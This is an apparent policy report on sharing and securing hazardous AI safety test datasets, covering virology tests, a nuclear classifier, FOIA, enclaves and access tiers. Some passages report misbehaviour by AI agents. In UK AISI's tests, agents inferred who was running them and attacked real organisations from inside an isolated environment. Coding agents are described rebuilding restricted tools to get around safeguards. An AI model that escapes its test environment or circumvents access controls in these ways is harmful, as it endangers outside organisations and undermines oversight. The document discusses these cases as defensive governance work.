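The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) also leaves out explicitly hazardous material, but access to its questions is restricted as well. The test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments. People learn much of this from experience rather than textbooks, so the questions are a better measure of practical help than a quiz on published facts. They would also be more useful to someone with bad intentions, which is a good reason not to post them online.

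Restricted distribution makes the scores harder to interpret. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts Beam, a recent AI model, among the highest-performing models on VCT. Beam's developers used only the 107 of VCT's 279 questions that don't require images. Virology experts scored 21.1% on the same questions. Readers without access to the questions can't tell whether the experts' score is so low because the questions are extremely hard or because some of the official answers are wrong, as happened with FrontierMath.

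Every laboratory that receives a restricted test is another place it could leak from. Sharing VCT more widely would therefore allow more checking but increase the risk of a leak. WMDP was released publicly, which meant accepting some risk at the start but has allowed public scrutiny ever since.

### When yeast replaces the virus

A proxy task replaces all the hazardous content with something harmless, as when NIST used television spoilers in ARIA. A tester could ask a model for help with baker's yeast to find out whether it can guide a novice through delicate laboratory work. Anyone could publish the task, repeat it or hire volunteers to try it.

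However, a model's skill with yeast may not match its skill with dangerous organisms. In the WMDP experiments, Li and colleagues trained a small model, Zephyr-7B, to forget hazardous material. Its score on WMDP's biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% it would get by guessing, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. On a test about yeast, the model would probably have looked as dangerous as before.

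Developers can create a similar gap by removing hazardous material from the training data. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that this is effective and selective in protein models, though further training may reverse it. As more developers adopt such safeguards, harmless proxies will become less reliable.

A proxy also can't test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, because the model should answer questions about a harmless subject like yeast. But a refusal test needs only requests, not answers, and a blunt request for a weapon recipe contains nothing a reader could use, so an agency could publish some of those requests.

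Agencies can check a proxy by running it and a small secret test on the same models. If the two tests rank 20 models in nearly the same order, the proxy is good enough for routine use. The 20 should include some models whose developers removed hazardous knowledge, since a proxy is most likely to be wrong about those.

### Do the scores say anything about weapons?

Critics object that answering questions is very different from making a weapon. Li and colleagues largely agree about high scores, because a model that does well on WMDP may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the right sequence of steps. They think low scores are more informative, because a model that does badly probably lacks the knowledge needed to help make a weapon.

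*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that completing a task proves a model can do at least that much, but failing doesn't prove that it can't, since a better prompt or better tools might have produced a success. The paper adds that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to another.

For a test of knowledge, Li and colleagues have the better argument as long as the model works alone. A model that scores 26% when guessing gives 25% almost certainly lacks the answers, unless it is hiding them. To check for hidden knowledge, Li and colleagues trained a simple program to read the answers from the internal activity of the models that had been trained to lose this knowledge, and it did only slightly better than chance. But many people now use agents that can search the web for information the model lacks, so a low score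 is much weaker reassurance about a model with internet access.

Another reply is that these tests don't have to predict attacks to be useful. Suppose an agency sees 30 new models a year and can afford four uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps real people. If 24 of the models score close to chance on a cheap quiz, the agency can choose among the other six. The quiz stops helping with this choice once nearly every new model does well on it.

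### A nuclear filter built without the secrets

Nuclear weapons are the hardest subject for a shared test, because even a good question may be secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the NNSA tested Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading model. Testing the model there meant the NNSA didn't have to share secrets with Anthropic.

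The partners then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. According to Anthropic, the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish talk about building weapons from talk about nuclear power, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. It then used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds more, ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the NNSA. The agency checked the labels, and Anthropic made improvements and repeated the process. Because the generated prompts were artificial, Anthropic didn't have to show the government its customers' conversations.

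In Anthropic's preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, so only about 80 were harmless. With a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%. If one in 10,000 real conversations about nuclear subjects were harmful, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 100 false alarms for every harmful conversation.

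Real conversations did prove harder to classify. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing events. A second system, which summarises flagged conversations in groups, correctly labelled these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught test queries from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

Other agencies could copy this approach by sharing the signs of danger but not the dangerous details. But the list of signs is sensitive too, because anyone who had it would know which words to avoid. Anthropic says it will share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Each company that also receives the list will add to the risk of a leak. Outsiders also can't check the accuracy figures, because only the two partners have seen the prompts.

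### Grading biological data by hazard

Developers of biological models currently decide for themselves what to leave out of training. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, complained that the lack of expert guidance leaves some of them "to make their best guess" (Euronews, 2026). Bloomfield and colleagues, including Pannu, propose replacing this guesswork with five biosecurity data levels.

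| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Proposed control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on the list below; most biological data | None, or optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species and survive | Verified identity |
| 3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease and evade immunity or medicines | Approval of each use |
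| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known ones | Screening in advance and the closest monitoring |

An independent board would write the rules, which would apply only to new data and would cover both private and publicly funded scientists. Applicants for human genetic data have sometimes waited months for decisions they found arbitrary, so researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to a neutral body.

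Bloomfield and colleagues put the strictest controls on laboratory measurements of what a virus does, because they assume a model can't learn this from genetic sequences alone. They acknowledge that one of the main doubts is whether this assumption will hold. Some models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will thrive. If that approach keeps improving, the strictest controls will apply to the wrong data.

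Another weakness is that the proposal covers only new data. Rules for future experiments wouldn't have stopped the researchers who improved Evo 2's knowledge of human viruses, because they used sequences that already existed. The proposal makes more sense for measurements that are still rare and expensive to collect.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a largely favourable post by a University of Virginia author, asks how the levels would have worked in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus on 10 January, and vaccine designers were using related data weeks before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that data might have counted as level 3 or 4. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting restrictions during an outbreak, but a committee would have had to lift them before anyone knew how serious COVID-19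 was.

An automatic rule would be faster. For example, restrictions could lapse as soon as a health authority confirmed that a new virus was spreading between people. But nobody could reimpose the restrictions if the outbreak died out, because the data would already be public.

Too much caution is also a risk. *Methods for safely sharing dual-use genetic data* points out that people who collect pathogen data may hesitate to share it, or even to publish their work, because they fear misuse. With clear levels, most of them could see that their data is harmless.

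Bloomfield and colleagues designed the levels for training data, but an agency could grade test questions in a similar way. It should grade the whole set as well as each question, and put the set at a higher level if the questions reveal more together than separately.

### Could someone demand the questions?

In the United States, anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, and an agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The Act has no general exemption for dangerous information. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that the Navy couldn't use the exemption for internal personnel rules to withhold data and maps about explosives storage at a base in Washington State. The Navy had argued that releasing them would endanger the base and the people nearby.

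Properly classified information is exempt from disclosure. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, lets officials classify information that the government owns or controls if its release could be expected to damage national security. They can also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the facts together reveal something new. The Atomic Energy Act is stricter about nuclear weapons design, which the government treats as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private.

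Classification would almost certainly protect a hazardous test set, but only people with security clearances could then work on it, and most academic virologists don't have one. An agency may therefore prefer "controlled unclassified information", the category NIST uses for its AITE programme. This label sets rules for handling the data but doesn't exempt it from the Freedom of Information Act. To refuse a request, an official still has to find an exemption that fits the contents.

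The exemption for confidential business information may apply when a company supplies the questions and keeps them private. It fits less well if government staff wrote them. This complicates the case for having agencies own the tests they commission, since a contractor with no further interest in the questions may have no business secret to protect. Federal law also lets government laboratories protect some results of joint research with companies, but only for up to five years.

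The law gives the weakest protection to harmless questions that an agency keeps secret to prevent contamination, such as questions on textbook biology. The Act requires agencies to release the parts of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. A requester might therefore be refused the dangerous questions but get enough of the harmless ones to spoil the test.

Congress could solve this with a short law exempting the questions and answers in active government AI tests from disclosure requirements. The exemption should not cover scores, error rates or the names of the models tested, because an agency could otherwise use it to hide poor work.

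British law is a better fit because the Freedom of Information Act 2000 has exemptions for national security and for information whose release is likely to endanger anyone's health or safety. As part of a government department, UK AISI could use either exemption, but it would normally have to show that the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

### Guarding questions from the model that answers them

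Testing an AI model can expose a dataset even if the dataset is stored securely. The tester has to show the model the questions, and if the model runs on its developer's computers, the questions go there too. The agency can avoid this by testing the model in a secure environment, as the NNSA did, but then the developer has to trust whoever runs that environment with its model, which is very valuable.

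A model being tested could also leak the test itself if it can send data out. In April 2026, UK AISI reported an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside an isolated environment. Despite the precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. Three months later, agents in one of UK AISI's hacking tests attacked real organisations. The institute found out because its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems.

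UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the repairs. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had set up the internet controls and live monitoring it had promised in August and reconsidered the design of the tests and their environments. Several teams worked on this, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. At the start of October, about two months after the incident, the institute said it could resume most testing and described the work so far as a first phase.

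Few agencies can spare several teams for two months, so they should budget for security from the start. Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, gives similar advice in *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026). Testers should work out in advance how an agent might misuse its tools, give the agent passwords that expire quickly, and practise shutting everything down. The guidance also warns against relying only on prompts or on the model's built-in safeguards. This matters for dangerous-capability tests because testers often switch those safeguards off.

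### One vault or several?

Keeping a hazardous test in one place can make a leak less likely. Suppose ten agencies each keep a copy, and each copy has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is nearly 10%. A single copy in a central store would be safer even if other countries' spies had more reason to attack it and this raised its chance of leaking to 2%.

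The comparison changes if the ten agencies hold different tests. Ten stores, each with a 1% risk of a breach per year, would lose an average of 1% of the material a year and would very rarely lose all of it. The central store would lose an average of 2%, and any serious breach could expose everything. In 2015, for example, the US government discovered that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people from its central personnel office.

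The best arrangement is probably one store for each hazardous subject, run by an agency that already guards similar secrets, with no copies elsewhere except a secure backup. In the United States, the NNSA could keep the nuclear questions. A small agency that can't afford good security shouldn't hold a hazardous set at all, because separate stores make sense only if each is well defended. Harmless tests and software can stay together in a public collection such as Inspect Evals.

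Agencies can also make leaks easier to trace. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest hidden marks and decoys for pathogen data, and both would suit test questions. An agency could word a few questions slightly differently in each copy it lends, so that a leaked copy would identify the borrower. Two borrowers could find the differences by comparing their copies, but a careless borrower probably wouldn't notice them.

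Agencies need to guard hazardous questions even after retiring them. Once models have seen such a question in training, it no longer works as a test, but it may be as useful as ever to someone who wants to build a weapon. An agency that retires one should destroy every copy it doesn't need for its records, including those in the test logs.

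## Who should get access, and how?

An agency can share a dataset without giving everyone a copy. Under tiered access, it gives fewer people access to data that is more sensitive, and at the stricter levels users receive only results.

| Level | What the user gets | Safety data it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Open download | A copy, with no questions asked | Testing software, retired harmless questions, public incident records |
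| Registration | A copy, after giving a name and accepting terms | Practice questions, mild attack prompts |
| Vetted access | A copy, after checks and a signed contract | Attacks that still work on current models |
| Remote analysis | The results of an analysis, but no copy | Real users' conversations, confidential incident reports |
| Sequestered testing | A score for a model | Held-out questions in current use |
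| Classified use | Access at a secure site, with a security clearance | Questions about nuclear weapons design |

Registration offers little protection, since people can give a false name, but it lets the agency write to users when it finds an error in the answer key. Vetting makes sense for working attacks because defenders need the exact wording, and a contract gives the agency some recourse if they share it. Remote analysis is better for private conversations because a researcher can count how often a chatbot gave bad advice about allergies without learning who has them.

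Vetting does little to prevent contamination, because an engineer at an AI company can be trustworthy and still be the wrong person to see a held-out test. Sequestered testing solves this problem because the developer needs only the score and can get it without seeing the test.

One dataset can also span several access levels. An agency might publish a summary of an incident, give vetted researchers the system's instructions, and allow only remote analysis of the full log. It can move working attacks to a less restricted level once developers have fixed the weakness.

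### The Five Safes

Statistical agencies have long lent out data that they can't publish, such as tax and school records. Many of them use the Five Safes, a framework that Britain's Office for National Statistics devised in the early 2000s. It breaks a decision about access into five questions:

- Safe projects: is this a proper use of the data?
- Safe people: will the researchers follow the rules?
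- Safe settings: does the place or computer system prevent misuse?
- Safe data: how much could the data reveal about anyone?
- Safe outputs: could the published results reveal anything confidential?

Suppose an economist wants to study bakers' wages. The agency approves her project, trains her, removes the bakers' names and has her work on a computer that can't copy files. An official checks her results before she takes them away. If a village has only one baker, a table of average wages by village would reveal that baker's pay, so the official asks her to combine several villages.

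An agency can loosen one control if it tightens another. For example, it might remove the harmful replies from the downloadable version of a red-team corpus but keep them for researchers who work on its secure system.

The paperwork can be fairly ordinary. IES's *Data Security Application* (2023), for restricted American education data, includes a licence agreement, a security plan and a sworn promise not to disclose the data. People who only use the data remotely have a separate security plan.

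The Five Safes don't specify how much safety is enough, so two careful officials could reach different decisions. The framework's inventors also probably didn't have trained AI models in mind as a research output. Models can memorise their training data, so a researcher who trains one on restricted attacks and takes it home may take some of the attacks with her. An agency should check a trained model before release, just as it would check a table of wages.

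### What PREDICT and IMPACT did with cyberattack data

The closest precedent for sharing safety data comes from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Protected Repository for the Defense of Infrastructure* (2008) describes PREDICT, a repository of internet traffic data for approved researchers that an outside contractor managed. The programme launched in 2006 and took the name IMPACT at the end of 2015. According to CAIDA's *The IMPACT Project*, few organisations had been willing to share such data because of worries about privacy, trade secrets and the law. (CAIDA, a research centre in San Diego, was one of the programme's suppliers.)

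The contractor ran a catalogue and handled applications, but the data stayed with the universities and companies that supplied it or with other hosts, so a break-in at the contractor would not have exposed it. Merit, a network operator that supplied some of the data, notes that central vetting spared suppliers from checking and monitoring each researcher, and researchers from dealing with each supplier's often arbitrary rules.

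All the data was free, and suppliers put each dataset in one of three classes. For unrestricted data, a researcher with an account accepted the terms online. For quasi-restricted data, the researcher did the same, but the supplier could refuse the request. Restricted data required a signed contract and approval from both the supplier and the contractor. IMPACT's *Account Requests* lists waiting times of up to 24 hours for unrestricted data and about a week from the return of the signed contract for restricted data.

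IMPACT's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2017), the contract for restricted data, limited use to named people and a stated purpose. Researchers could not try to identify anyone in anonymised data and had to report any leak immediately. When their 12-month licence ended, they had to renew it or certify that they had destroyed the data.

The programme had 1,987 users by July 2017, according to slides by its manager, *Information Marketplace for Policy and Analysis of Cyber-risk & Trust* (Kenneally, 2018). Of these users, 39% came from companies, 36% from universities and 11% from abroad. *Valuing Cybersecurity Research Datasets* (Moore, Kenneally and colleagues, 2019) counts 2,276 requests by September 2018 for 209 datasets from 14 suppliers.

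In data since 2016, quasi-restricted datasets, which carry light restrictions, attracted slightly more requests than comparable unrestricted ones, perhaps because the more interesting data carried some restrictions. Restricted datasets did not attract significantly fewer requests, but each had about five fewer approved. Suppliers may have refused more often, or applicants may have given up before their employers signed. An agency that wants wide use should therefore require signed contracts only for data that needs them.

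Moore and colleagues value the programme at $663 million by multiplying the 2,276 requests by $291,575, the median yearly cost of supplying data. This assumes that every request saved somebody that much, but their survey of users suggests a lower figure. Only about 60% of the 114 respondents had used the data, and 28% of those would otherwise have collected it themselves. Applying both shares cuts the avoided cost to about $112 million. The other 72% of those who used the data would not have collected it, so the programme may also have made some research possible, but nobody has estimated what that is worth.

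IMPACT announced that it would close in December 2018 for lack of funding, according to *question to the current NANOG keynote speaker (Paul Barford)* (Murphy, 2018), a message to a mailing list for network engineers. The programme seems to have continued past that date, since DHS's agreement with CAIDA ran until August 2020, though the last year was an extension without new money.

The announcement, as Murphy quotes it, also warned that permission to use existing data would expire. Researchers could have lost the right to use files already on their computers without breaking any rule. The contract allowed another body to take over the contractor's role, but only if DHS authorised one. An agency that lends out safety data should name a successor in advance, or let licences for the less sensitive data continue if the programme closes.

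### AITE brings the model to the data

In NIST's AITE programme, launched in July 2026, developers submit models and receive only scores, as in NIST's face recognition tests. Outside organisations supply the data, which NIST does not lend out.

The first three tests all give a model an image and some text and ask for a written answer. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes them:

| Subject | Why it matters | Trials | Scoring |
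|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots, tiny structures that trap single electrons | Experts now tune them largely by trial and error | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Variations in the human genome | Laboratories need carefully checked reference data | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety events | People struggle to watch many camera feeds at once | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

Mean squared error penalises one error of ten units as much as 100 errors of one unit. A detection cost function assigns one weight to each missed event and another to each false alarm. Such weights would also suit a refusal test, where a harmful answer and a needless refusal are both mistakes but rarely equally serious.

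NIST will publish a measure of uncertainty with each score. On the genome test, a 10% error rate would have a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points if the trials are independent. That is small enough to distinguish two models whose error rates differ by a couple of points.

NIST plans to accept new tests and models in four phases. It will start with a very limited number while it works out its procedures, then accept a small number chosen to add variety. It will accept a large number in the third phase and continue that growth in the fourth as needs change. The goal is hundreds of tasks with fully automated testing. NIST has set no dates because the pace depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part.

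NIST also wants AITE to hold controlled unclassified information, which could include operational data from other agencies. The road map lists enough security for such data as a feature of the finished programme. But NIST already promises in its FAQs to protect the data and models it receives as controlled unclassified information. A hospital or police force that wants to supply data should ask which protections exist now.

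The programme has produced little to judge it by so far. At launch NIST had results from one model, which its overview calls "Example Model 1" and describes as an open-source model from autumn 2025. Testing was due to begin in August. NIST warns against expecting scores on so few tasks to carry over to new data.

Two features would cause problems in a safety programme. First, NIST posts every result with the submitting organisation's name, and taking part is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad score can stay away. Second, a developer must hand over its model, which may be worth billions of dollars. This is easy for the developer of an open model but a lot to ask of a company whose business depends on keeping its model secret.

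### A test in which neither side sees the other's secret

A secure enclave could help with the second problem. It is a sealed part of a computer chip where programs can run on data that stays hidden from everyone outside, including the computer's owner. OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for this kind of work, tried one in 2024 with UK AISI and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues write in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that, to their knowledge, the pilot was the first practical test of NVIDIA's H100 enclaves for AI evaluation across two organisations.

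Neither side risked anything valuable. GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for UK AISI's secret questions. The test went as follows:

1. Each organisation put its asset on its own server, together with an invented mock version in the same format.
2. A researcher used the mock versions to write the evaluation code, then submitted it with rules for what could go in, what could come out and when it could run.
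3. Both organisations read the code and approved it. They could also check the enclave through attestation, in which the chip signs a record of the software it has loaded and an outside service confirms the signature.
4. The real model and questions travelled to the enclave in encrypted form, and the approved code ran there.
5. The results went only to the researcher who had started the test, and the enclave shut down and erased what was left.

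Anthropic never had to see the questions, and UK AISI never had to see the model's weights. Both could see the evaluation code and the model's architecture, its basic design. Sharing the architecture did no harm with GPT-2, but a company would probably want to hide a new model's architecture.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, and the computers needed only 71 seconds of that. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run. At that pace, 100 separate evaluations would take about 47 hours of meetings, so agencies would need to approve standard code once and reuse it. (Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, give a looser figure of under two hours for running the evaluation.)

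Beers and Toner conclude that the basic research problems are solved and mostly engineering remains. Trask and colleagues are more cautious, and their caution seems justified. A leading model needs many chips, and an outsider might learn something about the model from the timing of messages between the chips, which Trask and colleagues list as a problem for further research. Earlier enclaves also had flaws that attackers could exploit, and the H100 version was still in public beta at the time.

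An enclave doesn't make the approved code safe. If one line copies the questions into the results file, the enclave will run it. The researcher in the pilot could also import other people's software packages, which a reviewer would have to check too. Checking all of this is manageable for a short script but hard for a program with thousands of lines.

UK AISI would also need to know that the model in the enclave was the one Anthropic sells, since a company could submit a tamer version. Beers and Toner mention checks against switching models as a possible future feature.

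A simpler arrangement works when only one side has something to keep secret. In 2023, OpenMined helped outside researchers study whether the video site Dailymotion promoted sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion kept its data on a secure server and gave the researchers mock data. It then approved their code and ran it. The researchers found no disproportionate promotion of these videos. Dailymotion avoided a long legal review because the researchers never saw the real data. An agency could offer the same kind of access to the conversations from its red-teaming exercises.

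In March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined on evaluations where the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards, including ones for measuring AI's effect on productivity (*CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). The announcement doesn't commit CAISI to using enclaves for dangerous-capability evaluations, although it gives national security as one reason for keeping data confidential.

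### Can an AI agent rebuild what an agency has locked away?

Access limits achieve less if people can make their own copy of what they were refused. Biology is the main worry. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes access tiers for AI tools that help scientists design proteins or study viruses. Users of riskier tools would face stricter checks. NTI argues that managed access also makes it possible to oversee how people use a tool, but that oversight doesn't cover copies that users build themselves.

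Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents, which write and run software with little help, could let people get around safeguards by building or modifying harmful tools. The title of Hans and Bilionis (2026), *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, states a similar ability in a neighbouring field. In a study published in October 2026, UK AISI tested whether leading coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information, and considered what this means for managed access.

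If AI agents can reliably rebuild a tool from its published paper, restricting access to the tool mainly delays people who want it and keeps out those who lack the computing power or patience to rebuild it. An agency would then need to be as careful about publishing the paper as about releasing the tool. It could delay or withhold the details an agent would need, but other scientists need the same details to check the work.

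Datasets are harder to rebuild than software. An agent that reads a paper about a rainfall model might be able to write the forecasting program, but it can't recreate the 40 years of readings collected from 300 rain gauges. Similarly, a paper about a virology test doesn't contain the experts' answers or unpublished laboratory measurements. Agencies should therefore focus their strictest limits on data that is expensive to collect and exists nowhere else.

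Test environments fall in between. A detailed description of a network built to test hacking skills might let an AI agent build a similar one, which somebody could use to train a model to hack. An agency can publish a list of the skills the test covers without publishing a plan of the network.

### Who decides, and who can appeal?

In IMPACT, the contractor checked that applicants were real researchers and that the data suited their project, but did not judge the project's quality. This limit is sensible because an official who has to predict which research will succeed will probably favour famous universities, and may refuse projects whose likely conclusions are unwelcome.

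An agency sharing AI safety data could ask who the applicant is, why the project needs the data, how the applicant will protect it and whether the applicant has broken data-sharing rules before. It could skip the question about protection if the applicant will analyze the data remotely and never receive a copy. For hazardous material, a biosecurity or weapons expert should also review the application.

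IMPACT's rules gave suppliers too much power for an agency to copy them directly. They described a supplier's refusal as "absolute", and the researcher received the reasons only if they were available. Elsewhere, though, the same rules let a researcher submit a new application that met the supplier's concerns. In AI, a company that had contributed its incident logs could use such a veto to keep out its critics. It would be fairer to let the company object on grounds of privacy or security but leave the decision to the agency.

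Applications can also fail for trivial reasons. IMPACT emailed a colleague of each American applicant to confirm the applicant's job, and cancelled the application if the colleague had not replied after about 13 days and two reminders to the applicant. Someone could therefore have been denied an account because their manager was on a long holiday.

Applicants should get a decision with written reasons by a fixed date, and be able to appeal to someone who was not involved in that decision. Bloomfield and colleagues propose similar rights for users of pathogen data. When the reasons are secret, for instance because an intelligence agency suspects the applicant, a reviewer with a security clearance could read the file and decide whether the refusal was justified.

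Users may become careless after an agency approves them. IMPACT asked researchers to certify that they had destroyed expired data, and it gave no more data to those who neither certified this nor renewed. But certification does not prove that a researcher destroyed the data. Random inspections can also miss careless users. If an agency inspects 10% of its users each year, a careless laboratory has a 59% chance of avoiding inspection for five years. The agency should inspect the holders of its most dangerous data every year and rely on computer logs for remote users.

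Withdrawing access has the same weakness, since an agency can't be sure that a user has deleted every copy. It works far better for remote analysis, where the agency can close the account.

IMPACT could end a researcher's access immediately if it reasonably believed that the researcher had broken an important term, which makes sense for a suspected leak. But it could also end access in circumstances that threatened the reputation of the programme or of DHS, which might include a researcher using the data to show that DHS had made a mistake. A contract for AI safety data should state that embarrassing the agency or a developer is never a reason to lose access.

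### Small firms, open models, critics and foreigners

IMPACT's large share of company users suggests that vetting need not exclude business. But if researchers' use of restricted data caused harm, its contract made them cover the contractor's and suppliers' losses, with no general cap for private organisations. A large company's lawyers might accept that risk, but it could put a firm with five employees out of business. Agencies could cap liability for honest mistakes and keep it unlimited for deliberate misuse.

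The contract also barred people from signing purely as individuals. This excludes independent researchers, some of whom find serious flaws in AI models. An agency could let them analyze the data remotely, or ask a university to sponsor them.

Small developers could also lose out in sequestered testing. AITE tests models in the order they arrive, so a small developer could have to wait behind 20 versions of a large company's model. Limiting each developer to one model in the queue at a time would prevent this and make it harder to win by luck.

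An agency can test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on its own computers without an enclave or the developer's permission. This makes its test questions less likely to leak. But it also means that the developers of these models can't avoid a bad result by refusing to take part, as the owner of a closed model can. If an agency publishes scores for both kinds, it should also list the closed models whose owners declined a test. Otherwise, readers may think that only open models have problems.

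Critics need legal protection as well as a fair application process. In OpenMined's projects so far, the owner of the model or data could reject any research question. Beers and Toner want the law to protect researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions, and to require access for some important projects that owners would rather decline. They cite a proposed US law that would require social media companies to open their data to projects vetted by the National Science Foundation. Vetting by a science funder would also suit AI research, because a funder has less reason than a developer to reject questions that might have unwelcome answers.

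Researchers abroad had fairly good access under IMPACT if they lived in a participating country. According to Australia's DST Group, PREDICT began as a programme for American users and expanded to seven other countries, including Australia, Israel and Japan. A coordinator in each country vetted local applicants, who probably found this easier than applying to an office in Washington. Slides from CSIRO (2019) list eight more countries that were eager to join, among them Germany, South Korea and South Africa.

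IMPACT refused accounts to people outside its approved countries, and even unrestricted data required an account, so those people could not get any of it. A rule like this would especially harm AI safety, because many of the people who could test models in Kiswahili or Vietnamese live in countries that were not approved. An agency should apply country limits only to data that is dangerous to copy. A linguist in Nairobi could still send code to run on a restricted corpus, and only the checked results would leave the agency's computers.

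## Can an agency keep a dataset current and independent?

Researchers who get access to a public dataset may still find that it is out of date or omits results officials preferred not to publish. The US government has recently had both problems.

### How a national database fell behind

NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) describes publicly known security flaws in software and hardware. Its entries come from the CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which the non-profit company MITRE runs with money from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Each flaw on the list has a number and a short description. NVD analysts then add details, such as the flaw's severity and the product versions it affects, in a step NIST calls enrichment. Security software uses these details to work out which computers need repairs, so a flaw without them is easy to miss.

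The analysts generally kept up until February 2024, when their contract lapsed and the work almost stopped. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) attributes this to ordinary contracting problems. NIST relied almost entirely on one contractor, which a larger company bought in January 2021. The purchase made the contractor ineligible for the next contract, which was open only to small businesses. NIST's managers knew this by July 2022, but they didn't have a new contract in place until May 2024, and the new analysts didn't finish training until that November.

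Money ran short at the same time. CISA paid nearly $3.8 million in fiscal year 2023, about half of the database's funding, and did not renew its support for 2024. The division chief in charge was unwilling to ask for more, citing other priorities. NIST's leaders transferred extra money only after enrichment had stalled for over a month.

NIST then said publicly that it would clear its backlog by the end of September 2024, a target it could not meet. About 13,000 flaws were waiting at the start of June. Counting new arrivals, NIST needed to process about 6,200 a month, but it has not processed more than 5,000 in any month. By the end of 2025 the backlog exceeded 27,000. The inspector general expects more than 60,000 new flaws in 2026, or over 5,000 a month, so the backlog would keep growing even if NIST matched its best month every month.

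Some of the delay was avoidable. In May 2024 CISA began its own enrichment, using the same contractor. NIST didn't use CISA's results until March 2025, because its system could not show which agency had supplied which detail. The two agencies duplicated work at least 21,000 times, which cost NIST about $200,000. That sum is small, and the ten months of not using CISA's results probably mattered more. An agency that collects AI incident records could avoid this problem by recording the source of every field from the start.

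The inspector general also wanted NIST to stop scoring flaws that already had a severity score, partly because scores depend on who gives them. Pairs of specialists rated 69 flaws independently and gave identical ratings to only eight, or 12%. That figure understates how much they agreed, because each rating combines eight separate judgements. If the judgements were independent, two people who agreed on each one 77% of the time would agree on all eight only about 12% of the time. Similar disagreement is still likely in an AI incident archive that asks for a detailed severity score.

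NIST accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations but called the report unfair. Its lawyers argued that the law requires NIST to score some flaws, that the backlog coincided with a surge in reports as AI use grew, and that CISA had duplicated NIST's work. Submissions did rise by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). But that increase doesn't explain why the work almost stopped in a single month, or why NIST had no strategic plan for a database it considered a key part of national cybersecurity.

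In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every flaw in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Analysts now put flaws that attackers are already exploiting and flaws in critical software first, according to SecurityWeek's *NIST Prioritizes NVD Enrichment for CVEs in CISA KEV, Critical Software*. NIST also dropped enrichment for flaws from before March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). This removed much of the backlog without enriching it. The triage is reasonable, because 34% of the flaws already under attack had waited more than one working day for analysis. But people who use older or obscure products now have to research the flaws themselves or pay a company to do it.

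The inspector general also surveyed security professionals who had signed a 2024 letter complaining about the database. Three-quarters said they relied on it less than before, though 80% agreed that it still offered unique data. People who sign complaints are probably less satisfied than the average user, but their answers suggest that users rely less on a neglected dataset even when nothing fully replaces it.

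### The night the CVE list nearly lost its funding

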